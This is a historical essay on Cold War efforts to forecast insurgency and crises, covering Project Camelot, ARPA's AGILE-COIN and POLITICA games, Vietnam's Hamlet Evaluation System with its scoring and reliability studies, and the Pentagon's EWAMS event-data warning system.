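Chile was not among the countries SORO planned to study. But in the spring of 1965 Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was going there on other business, and he arranged with SORO to explore whether research there was possible. He told Chilean scholars and officials that the National Science Foundation was paying for Camelot and that several famous American sociologists were taking part. Both statements were false. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, a visiting professor in Santiago, had been invited to join the project and had declined, so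 he had papers naming the Army as its sponsor, which he showed to his Chilean colleagues.

The timing was bad, because American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic in April. Chilean newspapers on both the left and the right called Camelot a "Pentagon plot." In the Chamber of Deputies, the Communist Jorge Montes read out parts of SORO's own account of the project's aims and called the project espionage under the guise of science. He also said this espionage was already going on in Chile and eight other countries, but Camelot was still months from starting.

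Ralph Dungan, the American ambassador, knew nothing about the project. On June 14 he sent Washington an angry cable asking who had sponsored it and what Nutini was doing in Chile. Someone leaked the story to the American press, and Senator Eugene McCarthy called for an investigation. On July 8, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to begin, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara canceled Camelot.

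Camelot was cancelled for political reasons before SORO could build the model, so the cancellation is not evidence either way about whether the model would have worked. Doubts about whether it would have worked come from the theory behind it and the plan for testing it.

Rohde argues that the cancellation resulted largely from rivalry between the State Department and the Pentagon and had little to do with the science. The Defense Department had more than $20 million for social research in 1965, while the State Department's intelligence bureau had $125,000. The State Department had a representative in Camelot's planning group but no power to stop the project. It had worried about Camelot before the trouble in Chile, and in May it had asked the Army to drop a planned study of French-Canadian separatism, which it thought would offend Canada. The Army agreed on June 8, days before Dungan's cable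 arrived.

Allan Evans, a State Department intelligence official, told colleagues that the uproar in Chile let them act against a danger they had suspected but could not prove. Deitchman, at the Pentagon, saw "bureaucratically oriented malevolence" in the leaks. Both men took their own department's side, but by both accounts the State Department used the scandal to gain control over the Pentagon's research.

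### Prevention for whom?

Besides Nutini's lies, Galtung objected to Camelot's implicit assumption that the American army was a force for progress. SORO's description of the project gave him some grounds for this reading. SORO disliked the word "counterinsurgency" and wished for a pronounceable term meaning "insurgency prophylaxis," as if rebellion were a disease. It wanted to know how a friendly government could prevent a revolt, without asking whether that government deserved to survive one.

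The participants replied that they had been trying to make American policy less violent. The sociologist Jessie Bernard said the project grew from a conviction that people could achieve by peaceful means what they sought through violence. Her colleague Robert Boguslaw called it a search for "nonmilitary and nonviolent solutions to international problems." Camelot was also unclassified, and Hopper had invited foreign scholars to work on it. Galtung could expose the project only because SORO had sent him the papers, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of espionage.

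This is a good defense of the researchers' motives, but it does not answer the critics' worry about what the Army would do with the results. SORO's internal task statement described the purpose as helping the Army plan "advisory and assistance operations." Eckstein's essay recommended research on the best uses of repression and diversion as well as concessions, and treated both starting and preventing internal wars as possible aims of policy. A working model could have estimated the effects of land reform or of mass arrests, and the Army and its allies would have chosen between them.

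### Clearance and the Mansfield amendment

On August 2, 1965, President Johnson told the State Department to make sure that government-sponsored social research on foreign affairs was proper. The department set up a Foreign Affairs Research Council to review military and other government projects that involved foreign travel, contact with foreigners or other sensitive activities. Grants to universities were exempt.

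The council reviewed 284 studies in its first two years and turned down six. In the first year it attached extra conditions in 40 percent of cases, typically a higher level of secrecy or closer coordination with American officials abroad. It did not assess the quality of the research, and few of its staff had the training to do so. One State Department official said that clearance meant only that a project was "not likely to prove seriously embarrassing to the Government."

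The reform did nothing to make the research more accurate and may have made it less so. Camelot's openness had exposed it to critics, so the council often classified later studies. Classification protected the government from embarrassment but made it harder for outside scholars to find mistakes.

Similar work continued after the scandal. *Project Camelot and the Career of Cold War Psychology* (Herman, 1998) lists SORO projects in Colombia and Peru that began afterward, and reports that the Defense Department later told the Senate it had not ended any social science projects because of the scandal. Ambassadors sometimes kept researchers out. A month after the Camelot story broke, the American ambassador to Brazil stopped the Brazilian part of an Army study of communist subversion in Latin American cities, but the study went on elsewhere.

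In 1969 Congress imposed a broader limit, the Mansfield amendment, named after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. It barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent connection to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording the following year. The amendment applied to physics and mathematics as much as to sociology, and it owed at least as much to opposition to the Vietnam War as to Camelot. But it made projects like Camelot harder to justify. SORO had described its study to scholars as basic theory and to the Army as a planning aid, and under the amendment the Pentagon could fund such work only as a planning aid.

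### AGILE-COIN: a war among three villages

ARPA had its own plan, parallel to Camelot, to test whether anyone could simulate human behavior well enough to predict it. Its planners listed some of the obstacles in advance: data were scarce, and the model builders would have different values from the people they modeled. ARPA then paid for two games that ran into both problems.

Abt Associates, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designed the counterinsurgency games. Its president, Clark Abt, had conceived the TEMPER model at Raytheon and consulted for Camelot. The company finished its report on the first game, AGILE-COIN, in November 1965, four months after McNamara canceled Camelot. The game's name combined AGILE, ARPA's counterinsurgency research program, with COIN, short for counterinsurgency.

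Abt Associates' *Counter-Insurgency Game Design Feasibility and Evaluation Study* (1965) describes a simulation of the period when rebels turn from political organizing to terror and guerrilla war. Some players commanded government or insurgent forces, and others represented villages. The two armies moved from village to village, where they could recruit men, take them by force, kill people, spread propaganda or leave an ambush. Villagers declared their loyalty, passed on true or false information and tried to keep their people alive. In later versions, several players shared each village and elected a chief, and couriers carried messages to and from the armies so that news arrived late.

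To win, the insurgents had to hold the loyalty of 40 percent of the villages for three moves in a row and enlarge their force by a fifth. The government had to hold 80 percent of the villages for three moves and shrink the insurgent force by a fifth. In a game with three undivided villages, the insurgents therefore needed two and the government needed all three.

The company played the game fifteen times in six months with its own staff, government officials and scholars from Harvard and MIT, and kept changing the rules. At first villages grew food, and armies could win them over with workers and mechanical harvesters, which the players did. Critics complained that there was too little terrorism, so the designers removed food from the game, in effect adjusting the rules until it produced the kind of war they expected. They were entitled to concentrate on terror, but after this change nobody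 could use the game to test whether economic aid would work better than force.

Game 15 ended in a draw. The players for Village A flattered both sides. They told the government that they were trying to lure the rebels into a trap and told the rebels that the village was loyal and needed no ambush. Neither army left an ambush there after the first few moves, and the village finished with 84 men. Village B leaned toward the government until the government announced an amnesty, which the villagers took as a sign of weakness. It finished neutral, with 61 men. Village C finished with 64 men and sided with the government, which had never taken any of its men by force.

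Abt Associates observed in these games that players acting as villagers who had secretly turned against an army became servile toward it and professed more loyalty to it than to the side they favored. The other players found this surprisingly hard to detect. If real villagers behave this way, anyone who measures loyalty by asking about it will record some of them as loyal to the side they oppose.

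Other findings could not have supported a forecast. The company concluded that forcing a village's men into an army could make the village more loyal, because it now had relatives in that army, or less loyal, because it had lost them. An attack on one village could frighten its neighbors into obedience or make them sympathize with the victims. According to the report, nobody knew why villagers reacted one way or the other, so a programmer writing a rule for either case would have had to guess.

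Players also said that Western ideas about rationality, justice and competition affected their behavior. When the insurgents killed a government administrator, the players in his village felt no terror, and some preferred him gone because it made plotting easier. A Cambridge professor's reaction to losing a playing piece reveals little about how a farmer reacts to watching a neighbor die.

The company acknowledged much of this, writing that its results had no statistical significance and that the game was not "a predictive technique." But in the same report it recommended programming the simulation as a laboratory for forecasting the consequences of different policies, and argued that the only other way of "learning about insurgency" was "a series of costly wars."

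By November 1965 the computer version existed only as flow charts, which Abt Associates called "educated guesses about the nature of the game." The designers planned to have an expert work alongside the program with the same information. If the expert chose a different action, the program would prompt for a reason, and the programmers would change the rule or its weight. RAND would later base its programmed leaders on expert judgment too, but Abt's charts were further removed from real politics because they described how people had played a game.

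In 1966 Abt Associates showed its work to possible users. *Six Demonstrations of the AGILE-COIN Game* (1966) lists sessions at places that included the Army's Infantry School, the Air Force Academy, the Naval Postgraduate School and the government's foreign aid agency. The company's *Demonstration of Two Simulations of Internal Revolutionary Conflict POLITICA and AGILE-COIN* (1967) covers two evening sessions that June at a counterinsurgency symposium, where the players included ARPA's field staff. These sessions could show that officers and officials were able to play the game and might learn from it, but they could not test its predictions because there was no real village to compare them with. After studying twenty cases of urban insurgency, Abt Associates also made an urban version, URB-COIN, which it had played eight times when it reported on the work.

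### POLITICA: a country in four rooms

POLITICA, the company's other game for ARPA, was closer to Camelot's subject. It was about political conflict in Latin America before large-scale violence begins (Gordon, Blaxall and colleagues, 1966, *COCON-Counterconspiracy (POLITICA)*). Gordon, Blaxall and colleagues designed and tested it in late 1965 and early 1966, with help from students and teachers at universities near Boston.

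About forty people played politicians, officers, landowners, workers, students, foreign investors and others. The country had a capital, a provincial city, an industrial region and a farming region, each in a separate room with a telephone. Players could vote, strike, bribe, lie, form coalitions and attempt a revolt. Twenty-five minutes of play represented three months. The designers invented three countries, called Patria, Grenadilla and Inertia, to represent different stages of political development, and later added a scenario for a specific country.

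Each player had a power rating between 10 and 150. In a confrontation, the umpires added up the ratings on each side, and the higher total won. The winning leader's rating rose by 10 percent and the losing leader's fell by 20 percent. The losing side could turn to violence, which followed separate rules based on population and troops.

In an example with invented ratings, a general with 120 points confronts a union leader with 50, a student leader with 40 and a party leader with 45. The three civilians together have 135 points and win. The union leader, who led them, rises to 55, and the general falls to 96. If the party leader then deserts, the other two have 95 points, and the general wins the next confrontation by one point.

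This is a good way to teach students why coalitions matter and how quickly they fall apart. Gordon and colleagues also hoped that the game might forecast how real groups would respond to a crisis. They saw it as a strength that small changes at the start could lead to a different political outcome. That sensitivity makes a game worth replaying, but it is a serious problem for a forecaster. In the example, the general would have lost the second confrontation if his rating had been two points lower, and nobody can measure a real general's influence that precisely.

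In 1974 a report by the North American Congress on Latin America, a research group critical of American policy, called POLITICA a computer-planned coup d'état. Herman writes that the game predicted Chile would remain stable after a military takeover, and that this prediction encouraged American officials who wanted to overthrow President Salvador Allende. The Chilean military overthrew him in 1973.

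Her source is Daniel del Solar, one of the game's designers, as reported in a 1981 doctoral thesis. Del Solar did work on POLITICA, but helping to design a game in 1966 would not have told him how officials made a decision seven years later. The 1966 report describes a game played by people moving between rooms and mentions computers as a future possibility, so a computer forecast about Chile would have required a later version. The claim may be true, but one designer's account is weak evidence for it.

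### What researchers could explain by 1970

ARPA eventually asked Jesse Orlansky of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon, to review the whole field. Orlansky was not hostile to the work. Abt Associates had thanked him for his encouragement and criticism of AGILE-COIN, and Deitchman credits him with helping an outsider understand social science.

*The State of Research on Internal War* (Orlansky, 1970) began with a count that two other researchers had made for a Navy study. They found 380 conflicts between 1946 and 1964, about 85 percent of them internal, and 101 of 123 independent countries had been involved in at least one. Only 44 of the conflicts were guerrilla or civil wars, the kind that most worried the Army. Coups, mutinies and insurrections were far more common, and more than half of all the conflicts ended within a week.

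More than half the conflicts came without warning, and in another 18 percent of cases the researchers could not tell whether there had been any. About a third came with some warning, but the median was 14 days, so officials had two weeks or more in only about one case in six. Even these figures make the warnings look more reliable than they were, because the researchers counted only conflicts that happened and left out the times when similar signs appeared and nothing followed.

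It would be hard to do better because guerrilla and civil wars were rare. The same data show about 0.2 new conflicts per country each year, and these wars made up about 12 percent of the total, or roughly two in every 100 country-years. At that rate, even a good warning system would produce mostly false alarms.

Orlansky judged that the main ideas about internal war were "still in the pretheoretical stage." Researchers could not agree on how to classify such wars, let alone explain them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had divided wars into three types, and the political scientist Chalmers Johnson had identified six types of revolution. Orlansky found little basis for choosing among the schemes. He also found that the comparative studies had produced few generalizations.

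Statistical work had not settled much either. Several researchers had used factor analysis, which reduces many related measures, such as counts of riots, strikes and deaths, to a few underlying ones. But the results changed from one period to the next. When Raymond Tanter compared 22 measures of conflict across two periods, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.71, with a median of 0.44. At the median, countries' scores in one period account for about a fifth of the variation in their scores in the other.

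Orlansky's list of the research still needed reads like a critique of Camelot's plan. He wanted researchers to study comparable countries that had not had an internal war, a comparison Camelot's 21 cases would not have provided. He also wanted detailed histories of how rebels and governments had responded to each other, and research on what happened after the fighting ended.

Orlansky's most urgent request was for data on attitudes. Most theories explained revolt by what people expected and how they saw their rulers, yet hardly anyone had measured either. He wanted repeated surveys of representative groups in countries at war. Simulmatics had already learned how hard it was to get honest answers in Vietnam, and the American command was rating thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets every month based on reports from its own advisers.

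Camelot's planners had hoped for a system that would predict revolutions early enough to prevent them. Orlansky's last recommendation was for faster and more reliable ways to assess a country where an internal war had already broken out "with little warning."

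## The Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam

The American command in Saigon introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System in January 1967. It measured how far the South Vietnamese government had controlled each of some 12,000 hamlets during the previous month. The system made no forecasts, but officials who wanted to know how the war would end looked at the trend in the monthly figures and assumed it would continue.

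### McNamara's numbers

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, had run the Ford Motor Company and brought its statistical methods to the Pentagon. During the Vietnam War, his staff received counts of air sorties, captured weapons and enemy dead. None of these counts showed who governed a village, and the body count gave soldiers a reason to report any dead Vietnamese as a guerrilla.

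Information about pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control, was much worse. *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam* (Cooper, Corson and colleagues, 1972), a study for ARPA, describes an early 1964 plan for more than 100 indicators, which soon failed because it was too unwieldy. A simpler system followed, which marked areas of the country on a map in five colors. An American official in one province explained that when a South Vietnamese regiment spent a few weeks in a district, the number of communist attacks would fall and the map would show an improvement. The attacks would start again when the regiment moved on.

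In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to devise a better system. According to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*, McNamara had been impressed by a paper-based system that the Marines used to track guerrilla organization and villagers' attitudes, and wanted a similar one to cover every hamlet. The first design required American advisers to answer 191 yes-or-no questions about each hamlet. A typical district had about 50 hamlets, so its adviser would have had to give more than 9,500 answers a month. American agencies in Saigon agreed that this was impossible, and the designers cut the form to 18 multiple-choice ratings. They finished the design in about two months.

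### One hamlet's month

To rate a hamlet, the American officer advising the district chief filled out a worksheet with 18 indicators, nine for security and nine for economic and social development. He graded each from A (best) to E (worst), using short descriptions of the grades. For military incidents, E meant that armed Viet Cong units were in the hamlet at night and sometimes by day, C meant long-range fire at night and enemy activity in neighboring hamlets, and A meant no incidents in the area. He also noted how confident he was and answered questions about problems such as misconduct by American troops.

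The province headquarters reviews the worksheet and sends it to Saigon, where the ratings go onto punched cards. The computer converts each A to 5, each B to 4 and so on down to 1, and averages all 18. A hamlet under Viet Cong control gets no grades and is simply counted as "VC." The command's instructions, which the U.S. National Archives reproduces in NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, include this example:

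| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine security ratings | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Nine development ratings | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.9 |
| All 18 ratings | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |

This hamlet's average of 3.0 makes it a C, the grade for averages from 2.5 up to 3.5. The command described all A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure," which seems fair here. If the two rows of ratings were swapped, the hamlet would have good schools and clinics but guerrillas in the neighborhood. Its average would still be 3.0, so it would still count as relatively secure. Cooper and colleagues list this masking of poor security among the system's faults.

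A small change in one rating could also change a hamlet's overall grade. A hamlet whose eighteen ratings totaled 44 points received a D, which the command called "contested," while 45 points earned a C. If a new classroom raised the education rating by one grade, all 1,500 people in the hamlet could move from contested to relatively secure without any change in the military situation.

The command in Saigon sent the updated file to the Pentagon, whose analysts prepared reports for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, McNamara and the president. It also printed map overlays showing each hamlet's letter and charts of the trend over a year. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* quotes a RAND estimate that the system produced about 90,000 pages a month. Hardly anyone in Washington could read that much, and officials most often quoted the percentage of the population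 living in relatively secure places.

That percentage could rise even if government had not improved. Suppose 6,000 of a district's 10,000 people live in secure hamlets and 4,000 in contested ones. If fighting drives 2,000 people from the contested hamlets into a secure town, the secure share rises from 60 to 80 percent, although no hamlet has changed hands.

### Checking the advisers' ratings

The Army wanted an outside check on the system and hired the Simulmatics Corporation, which was already doing research in Vietnam for ARPA. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reports the results. Fieldwork began in August 1967. Teams of American officers and civilians interviewed advisers in 40 districts, about 18 percent of those with advisers, and promised them anonymity. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 residents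 and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The students did not appear to be part of the same study.

The researchers used the interviews to grade each hamlet in three ways. One set of grades came from the residents' answers and another from the hamlet chief's. For the third, the American analysts read both and made their own judgment. The study then compared these grades with the advisers' official ratings, with the following correlations:

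| Official ratings compared with | All ratings | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and for areas down to the district. They called the security ratings highly reliable, although a correlation of 0.53 means that the two sets of ratings share only about 28 percent of their variation. The official rating was within one letter grade of the residents' rating in 69 percent of hamlets, only slightly more than the 67 percent that the researchers calculated would occur by chance.

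There are reasonable excuses for some of this. The interviewers could ask residents about only 16 of the 35 topics on the worksheet, and villagers had good reason to be careful with strangers. Errors in the comparison grades would lower the correlations even if the advisers were right. Interviewing in E or Viet Cong hamlets was also too dangerous, and 82 percent of the sampled hamlets were Bs or Cs. The study therefore probably understates how well advisers could tell a safe hamlet from an enemy one, which is easier than telling a B from a C.

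However, the errors were mostly in the direction of optimism. Advisers rated 31 of the 106 hamlets more than a full grade higher than the analysts did, and only two lower by the same margin. Such overrating was most common in hamlets with over 2,500 people, at 11 of 27, compared with 5 of the 24 smallest. This would have inflated the national figures, which counted people as well as hamlets. Nearly all the optimism was about development, and on security the advisers were if anything slightly more pessimistic than the analysts.

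The advisers' working conditions explain some of the disagreement. Seventy percent found the worksheet's indicators difficult to apply, and a third visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets each month. More than half had no language training. Six of the 12 advisers who did not know Vietnamese gave noticeably higher ratings than the analysts, compared with one of the 16 who knew it. Three-quarters of the advisers relied for information on the district chief, who was responsible for the conditions they were rating. The advisers' answers about misconduct by friendly troops correlated slightly negatively with those of residents and chiefs.

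### Did advisers feel pressure to show progress?

Pool and colleagues found little sign that they did. Only one of the 40 advisers admitted considering how his superior would receive the ratings. Two said their Vietnamese counterparts had pressed them to change ratings, and both said they had refused. Province-level officials all denied judging advisers' performance by whether scores rose or fell. Their usual reason was that the scores could not reflect everything a fair judgment would have to consider.

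The study also examined the ratings. An officer trying to look successful might raise his hamlets' ratings steadily over his tour, but the researchers found no such pattern. This is better evidence than the interviews, since few officers would tell a visitor that they shaded their reports. It does not rule out a less obvious bias, which the researchers acknowledged, in which advisers noticed that a hamlet was getting worse but left its old grade in place.

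Pool and colleagues argued that the advisers' optimism did not affect trends. If every adviser rates his hamlets half a grade too high every month, the line on the chart is too high but has the right slope. This is true only if the bias stays constant, and some of their other findings suggest that it did not. Half of the new advisers changed their predecessors' ratings in their first month. After the command revised the form in May 1967, between 68 and 91 percent of advisers, depending on the region, changed ratings in June, compared with 17 to 55 percent in the following months in most of the country. Part of the trend therefore came from new advisers and the revised form. Pool and colleagues proposed putting an asterisk next to ratings that changed only because the adviser had changed his mind.

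### Before and after Tet

In November 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, said in Washington that the end of the war was coming into view. A month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that officials were trying to combine enemy infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads into a single "victory index." Intelligence officials had met in secret but failed to construct one, and they had orders to keep trying.

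On January 30 and 31, 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked most of South Vietnam's major cities and towns. According to official figures, about 67 percent of the population was relatively secure just before the offensive and about 60 percent at the end of February. The seven-point drop represented more than a million people, but it was small compared with the shock to American opinion.

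The January figures may have been accurate. A communist battalion could pass through a district on its way to a city without taking over any hamlets, and the system had no indicator for plans made in Hanoi, so there was no good reason to expect it to warn of an attack. Preparations for an attack could even improve the ratings, because guerrillas trying to avoid attention would cause fewer incidents.

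The February figure was also a plausible measure of the damage in the countryside, where government troops had left many hamlets to defend the towns. By the end of 1968 the relatively secure share had risen to about 76 percent. The Viet Cong had suffered very heavy losses in the offensive, and the government had moved back into the villages. A forecast that extended the 1967 trend would have missed both the fall and the size of the recovery.

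### The computer that said America had won

In a well-known story about the war, a Pentagon computer calculates that America has already won. In the version the military historian James Willbanks told in a television documentary, officials in 1967 entered data on everything they could count, including ships, tanks, helicopters and ammunition, and asked when America would win. After a weekend of calculation, the computer produced a single card that read, "You won in 1965."

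Nextgov traces the story's best-known printed version to *American Strategy in Vietnam*, a book by Harry Summers, an Army colonel. In that version, the incoming Nixon administration asks the computer the question in 1969, and after only a moment it answers, "You won in 1964!" Summers called it a "bitter little story" that circulated near the end of the war, and Willbanks described it as apocryphal.

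The two versions differ on the year, the administration and the answer, and neither identifies a program or anyone who saw the card. The abandoned victory index is the closest Nextgov came to finding a factual basis. Nextgov suggests that a trial version of the index might have shown the war was already won, but gives no evidence that one did. The story is best understood as a joke about officials who left out whatever they could not count. It isn't really about the Hamlet Evaluation System, which at least tried to measure politics and daily life in the villages.

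### Bayes' rule in the villages

The command responded to criticism of its letter grades by developing a new version of the system. It began collecting data for this version in July 1969 and replaced the old one in January 1970. Advisers now answered fixed factual questions instead of awarding grades, and a computer in Saigon calculated the grades by the same rules for the whole country. The file layout published by NARA has room for 82 answers about each hamlet and 86 about its village. The total was close to the 191 questions that Saigon had rejected in 1966, but advisers had to update only 25 answers every month and the rest every quarter.

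The program combined the answers using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The rule requires an estimate of how often each answer would occur in hamlets of each grade, and the command got these estimates from experts on pacification. For each grade, the program multiplied the probabilities of the answers it received. The grade with the highest product fitted the answers best.

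The questions and numbers in this example are invented. An adviser reports that guerrillas entered a hamlet once last month and that its chief usually sleeps there. Before processing these answers, the program treats all five grades as equally likely.

| Grade | Chance of one guerrilla visit | Chance that the chief usually sleeps there | Product | Probability of this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
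| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 29% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 47% |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 18% |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3% |

The products add up to 0.34, and the last column shows each product divided by this total. C is the most likely grade, at 0.16 ÷ 0.34, or 47 percent. To get a single score, the program can average the grades, counting A as 5 and E as 1 and weighting each by its probability. The result is 3.12, which rounds to 3, or C.

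The real program did this for 19 aspects of pacification, such as enemy military presence, law enforcement, education, and land tenure. Further rules combined these into six broader scores, then into three for security, politics, and socioeconomic conditions, and finally into one letter. The separate security score made it easier to see when good ratings for schools masked a bad military situation.

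The new method treated every district alike, and an adviser who wanted a better grade now had to misreport a fact. But the results still depended on the experts' judgment. The experts had supplied the probabilities, and the command couldn't check those probabilities because it had no set of hamlets whose true condition it knew.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, among hamlets of the same grade, the answers to different questions are unrelated. Suppose the adviser in the example also reports that residents saw guerrillas once, and the experts give this answer the same probabilities as the guerrilla visit. The probability of a C rises from 47 to 62 percent, although both answers describe the same event. With 168 answers about closely related matters, the program could easily assign too high a probability to one grade.

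In January 1971 the Pentagon changed the scoring to give more weight to political factors, including terrorism and the Viet Cong's underground organization. The files contained the advisers' original answers, so this time analysts could rescore earlier months under the new rules and keep the trend consistent.

### False precision or the best data available?

Critics thought the system made guesses look accurate. More than 250 advisers had applied vague descriptions in their own ways, and the computer averaged their ratings on the unjustified assumption that the step from E to D was equal to the step from B to A. Richard Goodwin, a speechwriter for Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, objected more broadly that the Pentagon was "calculating the incalculable." He thought the war depended on Hanoi's intentions, the will of the Viet Cong, South Vietnamese politics and the loyalties of the peasants.

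Belcher argues that reducing villagers' lives to data was itself a kind of violence. He describes the advisers as "embodied sensors" who turned what an interpreter told them about a farmer's life into a code that a machine could store. His argument is hard to test, but he also points out that a farmer's experience usually passed through a Vietnamese official or interpreter and then an American officer before it became a number, and that it could change at each step.

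Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification program in 1967 and 1968, defended the system, replying that critics objected less to the ratings than to officials who used the totals "in simplistic fashion" to claim progress. He admitted that this criticism was largely fair. The realistic alternative was also worse, since before 1967 Washington had relied on colored maps and on American and Vietnamese reports that often contradicted each other. South Vietnam had no reliable census, and the system's files became the only comprehensive record of where the hamlets were and how many people lived in them.

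Komer's defense is convincing for some uses. A security rating based on many small judgments was probably good enough to compare regions or notice a large change, such as the one after Tet. Pool and colleagues found it too unreliable for judging individual indicators in a single hamlet. Yet they also suggested that advisers could use the reports to choose priority areas for military operations, which requires knowing about particular places.

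Even perfect measurements would not have predicted the end of the war. According to official figures, more than 90 percent of the population was relatively secure by the early 1970s. South Vietnamese officials took over the reporting as American advisers withdrew, and the last data are from January 1974. Fifteen months later the North Vietnamese army captured Saigon with tanks and artillery. The government may well have controlled most of its hamlets until shortly before then, but its survival depended on whether its army could stop an invasion and whether the United States would help.

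### What the files were good for later

The National Archives received the data in 1976 and later converted the files into a format that modern computers can read. The data have been more useful to historians and social scientists than to anyone trying to predict the war, because researchers can compare thousands of hamlets without forecasting anything.

In 2009 the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the files to study where civilians were killed. The Viet Cong mostly killed selected individuals in places where they had the upper hand but not full control. American and South Vietnamese forces mostly used indiscriminate violence, such as shelling, in the areas the Viet Cong controlled most firmly. Both kinds of violence were less common in the most evenly contested areas.

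These results fit Kalyvas's theory that selective killing depends on informers. Where one side is fairly strong, people feel safe enough to denounce their neighbors, and there are still opponents to denounce. Where neither side is dominant, an informer has too much to fear from the other side. The advisers reported both the violence and the signs of control, so their misjudgments could have affected both measures. But if Kalyvas and Kocher are right, the original worksheet was seriously flawed, because it gave a hamlet an A for military incidents if there were none, and a quiet month could equally mean that the two sides were evenly matched.

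Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used the system's crude rounding to study the effects of bombing. The American military used the letter grades in choosing targets for air strikes. Comparing bombed hamlets with others would not show what the bombing did, because planners tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong were already strong, and those places might have had more guerrillas later even without the bombing.

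The computer calculated a decimal score for each hamlet, then rounded it to a letter grade. A hamlet that scored 3.49 got a C and one that scored 3.51 got a B, although conditions in the two were practically the same. The hamlet with the lower grade was more likely to be bombed. By comparing many hamlets just below and just above the thresholds between grades, Dell and Querubin could separate the effect of the bombs from the conditions that had attracted them, much as if the Air Force had chosen among these hamlets at random.

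"Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention" (Dell and Querubin, 2018) found that bombing increased the Viet Cong's military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in noncommunist civic groups. The paper also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. American forces relied on overwhelming firepower on one side and put more effort into winning over the population on the other. The firepower strategy seems to have led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes toward the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This result is less certain than the first, because the regions may have differed in other ways.

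The first result is also limited, because it applies most directly to hamlets near a threshold and some of the evidence about what happened after the bombing came from the same advisers, who might have rated a hamlet lower once they knew it had been hit. Still, it is far better evidence than the American command had during the war. Westmoreland had turned down Pool's proposal to study the question, but the monthly reports to his headquarters later supplied much of the data for an answer.

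## Crisis warning from news reports: the Pentagon's EWAMS

The Hamlet Evaluation System graded villages without any theory of why villagers took sides. In the 1970s the Pentagon applied a similar approach to relations between governments. Its Early Warning and Monitoring System (EWAMS) used newspaper reports to count what countries did to one another, and used unusual counts to estimate the probability of a crisis within 30 days. DARPA, known as ARPA until 1972, funded the system.

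### From causes to counts

To build TEMPER, Raytheon had to write an equation for how a government reacts when an ally drifts away, and had little evidence to base it on. Charles McClelland, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, avoided this problem by recording what governments did and looking for patterns. His World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) produced event data, which are news reports coded as records of who did what to whom, and when.

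McClelland (1975), in *Crisis and Threat in the International Setting*, observed that almost everyone who had recently studied crises had struggled to say how they differ from ordinary clashes between rivals. Counting also let researchers look for departures from normal behavior without first settling this question. Beal (1976), in *The Transition from Threat Situations to International Crises*, took this approach from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He distinguished threatening behavior, which monitoring can detect, from analysts' perceptions of threat.

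The approach suited the Pentagon because its staff already worked this way. *Crisis Warning* (Phillips and Rimkunas, 1978) describes "indications monitoring," in which duty officers read incoming information, look for anything out of the ordinary, and notify their superiors.

Stephen Andriole and Judith Ayres Daly, who worked on the program at DARPA, thought this process was out of date. In a 1979 article for Air Force Magazine, they described an analyst, perhaps only six months into the job, who arrives in the morning, gets coffee, lights a cigarette and starts on a mound of cables and wire reports. They put the "hit" rate of American warning between 1946 and 1976 at 54 percent, but gave no rate of false alarms.

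### Coding the news

The WEIS coders worked from *The New York Times*, recording public, official statements and actions that were out of the ordinary. The archived data set, McClelland's *World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) Project, 1966-1978* (2006), runs from January 1966 to December 1978. Hopple's *Final Report of the Cross-National Crisis Indicators Project* (1978) reprints the full scheme of 63 event types in 22 categories. EWAMS treated ten categories as cooperative, including promises, rewards and agreements, and twelve as conflictual, from rejecting a proposal to using force.

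Andriole and Daly reproduce one record from September 1978, shortly before the American, Egyptian and Israeli leaders met at Camp David. The Soviet news agency TASS had said that even the name of the place showed a bias toward Israel, because of the Star of David. The coders turned this into four numbers:

| Field | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 780906 | September 6, 1978 |
| Actor | 365 | Soviet Union |
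| Event | 121 | Charge, criticize, blame or disapprove |
| Target | 2 | United States |

The complaint added one to that month's count of conflictual events between the superpowers. An exchange of gunfire would also have added one.

A coder could reasonably have chosen a different number. Code 022 stands for a pessimistic comment on a situation, and EWAMS counted all comments as cooperative. But Hermann (1971) notes that McClelland and his colleague Gary Hoggard regarded comments as the routine diplomatic work that keeps the system going, neither conflict nor cooperation.

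The choice of which statements to count mattered because much of diplomacy is talk. *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Davies and Bell, 1978) lists 63 Soviet acts toward the United States from April to June 1978, including 24 accusations and 13 comments. Of the 63 acts, 32, or 51 percent, were conflictual. Excluding the comments would have raised that share to 64 percent.

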